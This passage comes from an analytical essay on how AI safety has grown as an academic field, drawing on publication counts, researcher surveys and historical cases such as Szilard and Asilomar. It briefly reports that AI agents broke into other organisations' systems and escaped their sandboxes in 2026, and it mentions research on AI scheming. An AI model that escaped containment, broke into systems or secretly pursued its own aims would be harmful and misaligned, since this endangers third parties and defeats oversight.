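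*Whose Safety?* repeated part of its work with a model from another company. The two models agreed on 98% of papers when deciding which to keep as possible work on safety or ethics. They agreed on 85% when judging whether that concern was a main purpose of the paper or a side note, but most papers passed this test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.46. A human reviewer looked at 34 of the disagreements and sided with the original model in 29.

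The two counts differ more on rare topics. *Whose Safety?* found only 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risks, out of 2,182 on safety, while the other count has 101 out of 2,328. Part of the gap may be due to the 2026 papers, which *Whose Safety?* excluded. Few of the safety papers address a catastrophe directly, but a researcher may study interpretability in order to catch a dangerous model. *Whose Safety?* therefore goes a little too far when it argues that catastrophic risk dominates the field's public case but is almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

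ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Annual output roughly quadrupled over that period. By contrast, the three conferences accepted only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023.

Most of the difference comes from ETO's definition, which covers any research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes explaining decisions, removing unwanted bias, and making sure a system still works when its input is noisy. A study of whether medical scanner software can handle blurred images could qualify. ETO also searched hundreds of millions of articles from every kind of outlet, and used a model trained on its staff's judgements.

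ETO's 2% covers the years before the jump. Safety's share at the three conferences was a little under 1% from 2019 to 2023, so ETO's broad definition gives about twice the share for nearly the same period. Neither figure is wrong, but because they measure different things, the difference between ETO's 2% and the 8.3% for 2026 doesn't show that safety's share has quadrupled.

ETO's newer almanac data, for 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 AI safety articles with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese one. Annual output grew by 66% in the United States and 365% in China. The six most productive organisations are all academic, led by Carnegie Mellon (646 articles) and Tsinghua (588).

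Comparing one ETO edition with the next doesn't reliably show a trend. Americans contributed to 30% of the 45,000 articles in the earlier edition, or about 13,500. The newer edition replaces 2018 with 2024, when far more people were publishing, so the American total should have risen, but it is about 1,700 lower. ETO must have changed its data or methods between editions.

### Safety and ethics as separate communities

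AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions, was much larger than AI safety in 2020. *Whose Safety?* reports that the share of papers on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% through 2025. AI safety overtook AI ethics that year, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

*Mind the Gap!* describes two arguments that keep the groups apart. Some ethics researchers think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Some safety researchers and engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. The first argument assumes that ethics and safety compete for the same resources. The steady share of ethics papers at conferences is mild evidence against such competition there, but that share might have risen if safety research hadn't grown so fast.

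Its co-authorship network covers the 4,564 researchers who wrote at least two of the 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety community or the ethics community. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

However, the network is less divided than it appears from the 83.1% figure. By the study's own classification, 51% of these researchers had some safety and some ethics in their work. The study also warns that a few people hold the communities together, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the communities. But when the team shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of that dependence therefore comes from a few very prolific authors, whom almost any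 co-authorship network would have, and little of it from the division between safety and ethics.

The two groups also use different evidence. *Whose Safety?* found that 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 11% of safety papers. About 1% of safety papers study people, and none of the 2,182 names Black communities. The paper, written from the perspective of Black studies, argues that AI safety claims to protect humanity but has left some people out.

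Some of this follows from the definitions, since the classifier sent most work on social bias to ethics. *Whose Safety?* acknowledges this and adds a measure that doesn't depend on the classes. Of 254 papers about race, only 3 describe the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others do concern safety tools, such as toxic-language filters that work badly for speakers of African American English. The field's borders therefore depend partly on vocabulary, but that vocabulary affects which harms a safety researcher is likely to look for.

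*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers, about 71% of them in academia. Technical researchers collaborated less often with other disciplines and put less value on studies of people. Most respondents came through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference exists partly to bring the two groups together, so the reluctance is probably stronger among technical researchers who wouldn't attend.

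### What do AI researchers believe?

Concern about AI safety spread through computer science well before research on it did. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 69% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. But only 1% of the papers at the three conferences in 2022 were about AI safety. Pestel and Oswald found a similar gap between concern and research among economists.

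The answers about how bad things could get are harder to interpret. In the 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while 25% put the chance at zero. In a larger survey in 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. About 68% of the same respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

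One reason for the spread may be that many AI researchers have never studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many machine learning experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried. Because the survey was taken at a single moment, it can't show whether learning about the subject makes people worry or whether people who are already worried are more likely to read about it.

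More recent interviews suggest that the worry has become more specific. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. This is close to what Good described in 1965. Seventeen also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for research and coding to themselves, which would leave academics unable to examine the models that worry them most. The group is too small to represent the discipline.

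### What caused the jump after 2023?

The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, while the total number of papers grew by only a third. The best explanation is that capable chatbots gave researchers something to experiment on.

The timing fits a reaction to ChatGPT. Papers presented in 2024 were mostly written between the summer of 2023 and the spring of 2024, about seven to eighteen months after its release. The topics fit too, since red-teaming a chatbot or training it to refuse requests made little sense before there were chatbots worth attacking. Carnegie Mellon's CoRe Safe AI makes the same point about alignment, which used to be an abstract idea about future agents and now has concrete examples in the training of language models. The fields in Muehlhauser's studies also did best when newcomers could start useful work right away.

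The public statements came in the same few months as the chatbots, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures probably made the subject more respectable. But doctoral students also need experiments they can run, and 69% of surveyed researchers already wanted more safety work in 2022.

Dedicated AI safety funding explains less of the growth than one might expect. Open Philanthropy is credited with 120 papers, about 5% of the total, and the share of papers with any tie to the safety organisations fell as the field grew. The funding could still have mattered indirectly, by paying for early papers that later researchers built on or for the training of people who then found ordinary academic jobs. The count also leaves out government grants and the budgets of companies that aren't on its list, so it can't rule out a large role for general AI funding.

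There is little direct evidence about student demand. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction, compared with 70% in a national poll of voters the year before. Agreeing with the statement does not mean a student would choose the topic for a thesis. Respondents to the survey by Bo and colleagues had worked in the field for 4.4 years on average, so many had started before ChatGPT. But most needed a publication or a senior position to be invited, which would have excluded many recent students.

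The jump would be least impressive if it came from relabelling. A researcher who once studied attacks on image classifiers can use much the same skills to study attacks on chatbots, and the new paper will count as safety where the old one counted as reliability. Papers from every year were classified under the same definitions, so a fashionable word in the title shouldn't have been enough to make a paper count as safety. But the definitions favour highly capable systems, so the same kind of work can change class because the models have changed.

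Many researchers may have moved from older reliability problems to newer safety ones, which would be consistent with ETO's broad count. American output on ETO's wide definition grew by only 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the narrow count at the three conferences rose from 9 papers to 370. The comparison is rough, because ETO's figure covers a single country and all kinds of outlets. Movement out of ethics can't have been the main source, since ethics papers roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025.

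Someone who spent ten years on image classifiers and now looks for ways to stop a chatbot helping with a bioweapon has still changed topic, so the discipline has taken up something new. The case is weaker when only the introduction of the paper has changed. Nobody can tell these two kinds of change apart from abstracts alone, and the difference matters for whether the field would last. People who came because language models were the obvious thing to study could leave when another topic becomes more obvious.

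### Have universities changed since the summer of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents could become focusing events for universities, but there is little evidence of an effect so far.

The clearest change is in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research in November 2026. About 80 researchers at the center, which is based at Binghamton University, are to test AI systems independently of the companies that make them. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, one of its leaders, told CBS News (*Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*) that they could work on how "to prevent agents from escaping their sandboxes", the closed environments in which developers run them. Agents had escaped in roughly this way that summer.

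But the incidents can't explain why the centre exists, because the plan was older. In January, SUNY (2026), the state university system, had announced a centre at Binghamton with almost the same name, funded with $30 million from a group of donors and $25 million from the state. The November launch also had another motive, since New York's new AI safety and transparency rules take effect in January 2027, as *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) points out. The incidents may still have influenced the centre's agenda, and perhaps the size of the launch.

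It also isn't clear how many new posts the centre will create. The researchers will stay at their own institutions and share the state's supercomputing facilities, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026). Researchers who already have jobs can start quickly, as the ozone researchers did, but they can also drift back to their other projects.

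Federal funding shows no obvious response. In August the National Science Foundation announced a dozen funding opportunities worth $1.5 billion, in fields from astronomy to computing systems, but FedScoop's report, *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*, mentions no programme for AI safety. This is weak evidence, because a short news report may leave programmes out and the agency would have planned most of these calls before the summer. Universities are even slower. A department that decided in September 2026 to hire an AI safety specialist would probably not have that person teaching before autumn 2027.

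## What can the earlier cases tell AI safety researchers?

Nobody can use the earlier cases to predict when AI safety will become a self-sustaining field, because the estimate shifts by fifteen years depending on the starting date chosen. The cases are more useful for narrower questions, such as what happens when a few organisations own the equipment. They also give good reasons to involve universities in AI safety, but weaker reasons to base most of the work there.

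### Szilard's warnings

People worried about AI have often looked to Leo Szilard, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first atomic bomb. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to see whether he had foreseen a danger and reduced it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions, with a warning that nobody had independently vetted them.

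Szilard correctly predicted a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. His patent achieved little, and parts of it were wrong, according to the Nuclear Museum. He had more success persuading physicists and journal editors to hold back sensitive results. But the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and that paper led several countries to start weapons programmes. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered, because Germany was far behind for other reasons.

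AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* explains why anyone studying AI would care. Sceptics had suggested that AI safety work combines six features that successful efforts rarely have:

1. The danger is unlike earlier ones.
2. Few eminent scientists are worried.
3. The prediction depends on complicated reasoning.
4. The remedy is useful only against this danger.
5. People get little feedback on whether they are succeeding.
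6. Work starts at least fifteen years before the danger is due.

Szilard's patent fits most of this list. It shows that someone once made such an effort, but it achieved little, so it is poor evidence that such efforts succeed.

Other physicists mostly ignored Szilard for at least five years, partly because nobody had yet discovered fission. Chemists in Berlin discovered it in late 1938, and by the middle of 1940 many key physicists and editors had agreed to secrecy. An experiment that any good laboratory could repeat seems to have persuaded them faster than Szilard's arguments had. ChatGPT may have had a similar effect on concern about AI safety.

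*Are you really in a race?* argues that Szilard and his colleagues mainly hastened a dangerous technology by warning of a German bomb, since Germany decided in 1942 against a project on the American scale. Grace's findings weaken this charge. The letter that Szilard and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a government committee, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of American work. It is still sensible to check whether a rival is really racing.

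### Asilomar as a model

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) compares the biologists' 1975 meeting with AI safety on the same six features. It finds a fairly close match on most of them, but two large differences. Eminent biologists led the effort, whereas AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk when Grace was writing. The biologists were also concerned with experiments they could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they had spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

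Both differences have shrunk since 2015. Hinton and Bengio have signed a public warning about extinction, and researchers can now look for some of the feared behaviour in existing systems. Asilomar is therefore a better comparison today than when Grace made it.

It still can't show that the precautions would have worked, because the feared accidents turned out to be extremely unlikely. Even precautions that work may only delay a catastrophe, as an example from Grace shows. Suppose dangerous organisms escape once a month on average, and precautions reduce that to once every two months. If each escape gives people a stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, they only delay its destruction by a month on average. Precautions of this kind offer little comfort to someone who fears a single irreversible failure of AI.

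Grace also found no sign that anyone had foreseen recombinant DNA years ahead. The biologists reacted strongly without a field to advise them, and no field of accident research formed afterwards. AI researchers who copy Asilomar should therefore expect to get rules sooner than an academic field.

AI safety researchers may not even get rules like those the biologists agreed on. Everyone observed the biologists' pause in the 1970s, but the leading AI companies kept training models after a 2023 open letter called for a pause. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the biologists could agree because their field was small and competition was weaker.

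### Other attempts to learn from history

In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), Loke looked for more cases in which scientists or companies restrained a technology with little help from government, found 20 candidates, and examined six closely. The two most successful were Szilard's secrecy campaign and Asilomar. Restraint seemed more likely when the danger was easy to see, the government threatened to step in, the field was small, and both eminent scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported it.

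Loke inferred that people worried about advanced AI could do more to connect their concern with familiar problems, such as data privacy and biased algorithms. One commenter on the study objected that the cases show only that a visible danger helps, not how to make a danger visible. Atomic bombs and new germs are much more dramatic than data privacy, so the same cases could support talking about the most dramatic risks. Another commenter warned that a forced connection would put off people who noticed it.

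The objections are sound. Loke spent only an hour or two on each candidate, and warned that findings from so few cases, many of them from biotechnology, might not generalise. The study is a reasonable source of ideas to test, but it can't show which of the conditions matters most.

Other writers have used history to ask how governments should control AI, rather than how academics take up concerns about its risks. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer concludes that nuclear-style international control could suit AI that is very dangerous and needs scarce equipment that inspectors can monitor, but that the rules for genetic engineering are a better guide if dangerous AI is easy to obtain. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) found that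 radical plans to control atomic energy could win broad support between 1944 and 1951, but that this support could be tenuous and cynical.

### A rough estimate for AI safety

Snodin and Kinniment's ten technology fields are the nearest thing to a reference class, a set of past cases from which to start a forecast. The eight that became self-sustaining took 5 to 63 years to do so, with a median of 18. AI safety could reasonably be dated from 2000, when the organisation that became MIRI opened, or from 2015, when university researchers could first win grants for the subject.

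| Starting year | After the median lag | Full range | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2018 | 2005–2063 | 26 years |
| 2015 | 2033 | 2020–2078 | 11 years |

AI safety is eight years late if we count from 2000, but has seven years to spare if we count from 2015. Snodin counts from when someone first deliberately explores a technology, which favours 2000. But there is good reason to start in 2015 when measuring how quickly universities respond once money is available.

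The estimate also has to allow for the years that have already passed. Suppose AI safety is not yet self-sustaining, which is unclear. If it started in 2015, it has already taken longer than the 5 years genetic circuits took, so it should be compared only with the other nine fields. Their lags are 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26, more than 31, more than 40, and 63 years. The median is 26 years, which moves the estimate from 2033 to 2041. If AI safety started in 2000, the only comparable fields are the three that went more than 26 years without becoming self-sustaining. Two of those still weren't self-sustaining when Snodin wrote, and three cases are too few to estimate a date.

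If AI safety is already self-sustaining, it took at most 11 years to become so by one count and at most 26 by the other. The shorter time would make it faster than every field in the sample except genetic circuits, and the longer would make it slower than most.

### Why the forecasts for AI matter

An 18-year lag is acceptable if the danger is 30 years away but far too long if it is two years away. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) projected that by early 2027 AI agents might complete programming tasks that take a human expert a full working week. It noted that some experts thought agents could soon do months of such work on their own. It also warned that a trend measured on short tasks may not hold for long ones. Besides programming, research involves choosing questions and judging answers.

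In the large 2023 survey, AI researchers predicted much slower progress. Their combined answers put the chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task, including AI research, by 2047 at 50%. That survey is now three years old, and outperforming people at every task is a far more demanding standard than automating one kind of work.

A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. If machines can do most AI research by 2028, she will still be in training when companies make some of the most important decisions about how to use them. If that takes until 2047, she will have 15 years after her doctorate to do research and train students of her own. The same delay therefore matters much more in the first case. Automation might speed up her experiments, but it would do less to speed up the committees that create posts and approve courses.

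The forecast also affects what a funder should pay for. A funder who believes the fast forecasts should mostly support people who already have salaries and can change topic at once, as the ozone and nuclear winter researchers did. One who believes the slow forecasts has more reason to endow professorships. A funder who isn't sure could reasonably do some of each, though each endowed post ties up a great deal of money.

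### How AI differs from the earlier dangers

The table compares AI with three earlier dangers on six features that could affect how academics respond. The entries are simplified.

| Feature | Ozone loss | Nuclear war | Recombinant DNA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the field create the hazard? | No, companies made CFCs | Physicists did, but many later scholars did not | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial stakes | Large for a few manufacturers | Mostly military | Small in 1974, then growing | Very large |
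| What researchers could test early | Each main step of the theory | Single explosions, but not a war | Very little by 1975 | Present systems, but not future ones |
| Focusing event | Ozone hole (1985), after research began | Hiroshima (1945) | None | ChatGPT (2022), then break-ins by AI agents (2026) |
| Who owned the equipment | Government agencies and universities | Governments | Universities | A few companies, for the largest models |
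| Research outside universities | Some, at agencies | A great deal | Little in 1974 | A great deal |

People who create a hazard may misjudge how dangerous it is, even though they know it well. Grace reports that Paul Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed biologists calling their own experiments safe while doubting the safety of other people's. Robert Pollack, who first objected to Berg's experiment, said he would probably have rationalised his worries away if they had threatened his own work. Rowland had no such conflict of interest, since he studied CFCs but didn't make them. Many AI safety researchers work for the companies whose models they study, so they may have the same conflict as the biologists.

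Commercial stakes don't always make a field less careful. Berg thinks the prospect of commercial products ended interest in banning recombinant DNA research. Yet companies, which weren't bound by the guidelines, followed them more rigorously than most universities because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to comply. CFC manufacturers fought regulation but willingly called for more research. AI companies are similarly unlikely to stop safety research, but they can influence which studies their staff do and publish.

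AI safety researchers can easily test today's chatbots, but the systems that many of them worry about don't exist yet. Genetic toxicologists were in a similar position, and the cheap Ames test drew them away from studying inherited harm. Few of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences directly address catastrophic scenarios. Some shift toward what can be tested now is useful, since methods that work on a chatbot may also work on its successors, but no one can check this in advance.

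Specialists had proposals for new research before the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, as they did before the anthrax letters. But the letters killed people, and the break-ins have so far had little visible effect on universities.

AI safety probably differs most from the earlier cases in who owns the equipment. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, less than a decade ago an academic could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing. Ozone research was expensive too, but NASA did not sell CFCs. Nuclear winter is a closer parallel, because the weapons laboratories have classified data and far more computing power than the universities that challenge their conclusions.

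### The case for universities

Much AI safety research now takes place at companies and at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Many of the people involved know one another, depend on the same donors and publish first on the online forum LessWrong. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who fear that such a close community could fool itself. They compare research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. People who hoped to find language tended to see it in ambiguous signs. The team thinks people who already fear rogue AI may over-interpret a model's behavior in the same way.

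This is a good argument for stricter experiments but a poor one for moving AI safety research into universities, since most of the ape-language researchers were academics. Herbert Terrace, who did much to discredit their claims, was a psychologist at Columbia University who had tried to teach a chimpanzee language himself. He changed his mind after he saw on video how often the chimpanzee copied its teachers. A non-profit can publish the equivalent records, which are its prompts and the model's full answers. Universities can add critics who don't need the community's approval to keep their jobs.

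Universities might also make the subject more trusted. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics saw research on existential risks from AI as "very fringe". Drexler's experience with nanotechnology shows how much such a reputation can matter when hostile scientists control the jobs. But a university's name only helps so much, as Oxford's institute found. Berg attributes the trust biologists gained at Asilomar to their openness about the dangers of their own work and to the presence of journalists. Companies and non-profits could also be open about the dangers of their work and invite journalists.

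The need to train researchers is a stronger argument for permanent university posts. AI safety has plenty of recruits. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But MATS and similar programmes depend on a few donors. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) In the 1960s, plenty of arms control work also took place outside universities, but the field's leaders feared they would have no successors. That fear lasted until the Ford Foundation paid for university centres, which have since outlasted several changes of funder. Short courses can supply researchers quickly, but permanent teaching posts give a field some protection when a donor leaves.

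The last argument is independence from companies. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expect a paper to fail such a check may never start the project. A university can't stop an academic from publishing in the same way, but it can have commercial interests too, as Stanford did when it applied to patent recombinant DNA methods. Non-profits can also be independent, though those in AI safety often hire from the companies they evaluate.

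### The case against

The most common complaint about universities is that they're slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center pointed out that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to write papers at all.

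Academic computer scientists partly avoid publication delays by posting papers online before review. Research on ozone and nuclear winter also moved quickly, and universities are slow mainly at creating posts and courses. AI safety researchers outside universities have told Krueger that they don't publish in ordinary venues because everyone they want to reach already works with them, they don't know how to write such papers, or they're too busy. Of these reasons, only being too busy has much to do with speed.

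Access to models and computing is a more serious obstacle. Krueger said many researchers feel that they must join a company to work on the best systems, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. Pay also draws researchers to companies, as the average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. The nuclear winter researchers published influential results without classified data, though better access might help settle their disputes. University researchers can probably do good work on openly available models, but they will need a company's cooperation to answer some questions about its newest system.

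Finally, a large discipline may dilute the subject, because academics who need grants can adopt a fashionable label and carry on with roughly what they were doing. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that academics had taken up mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of a model's internal parts, because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund.

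History supports this worry more than the complaint about speed, since research on both nanotechnology and mutagens moved away from its founders' concerns as it grew. But a small community can follow fashions too. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blames the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability on Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Some academics who study language also complain that newcomers to the subject keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences.

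Bioethicists worked both at the independent Hastings Center and in universities. AI safety researchers could divide their work similarly, with non-profits and companies running urgent tests while universities teach and do slower checks. But medical schools had a steady reason to keep teaching ethics, because hospitals needed people who could advise on it. Computer science departments will have a comparable reason to teach AI safety only if employers or regulators regularly need graduates who can judge whether an AI system is safe.
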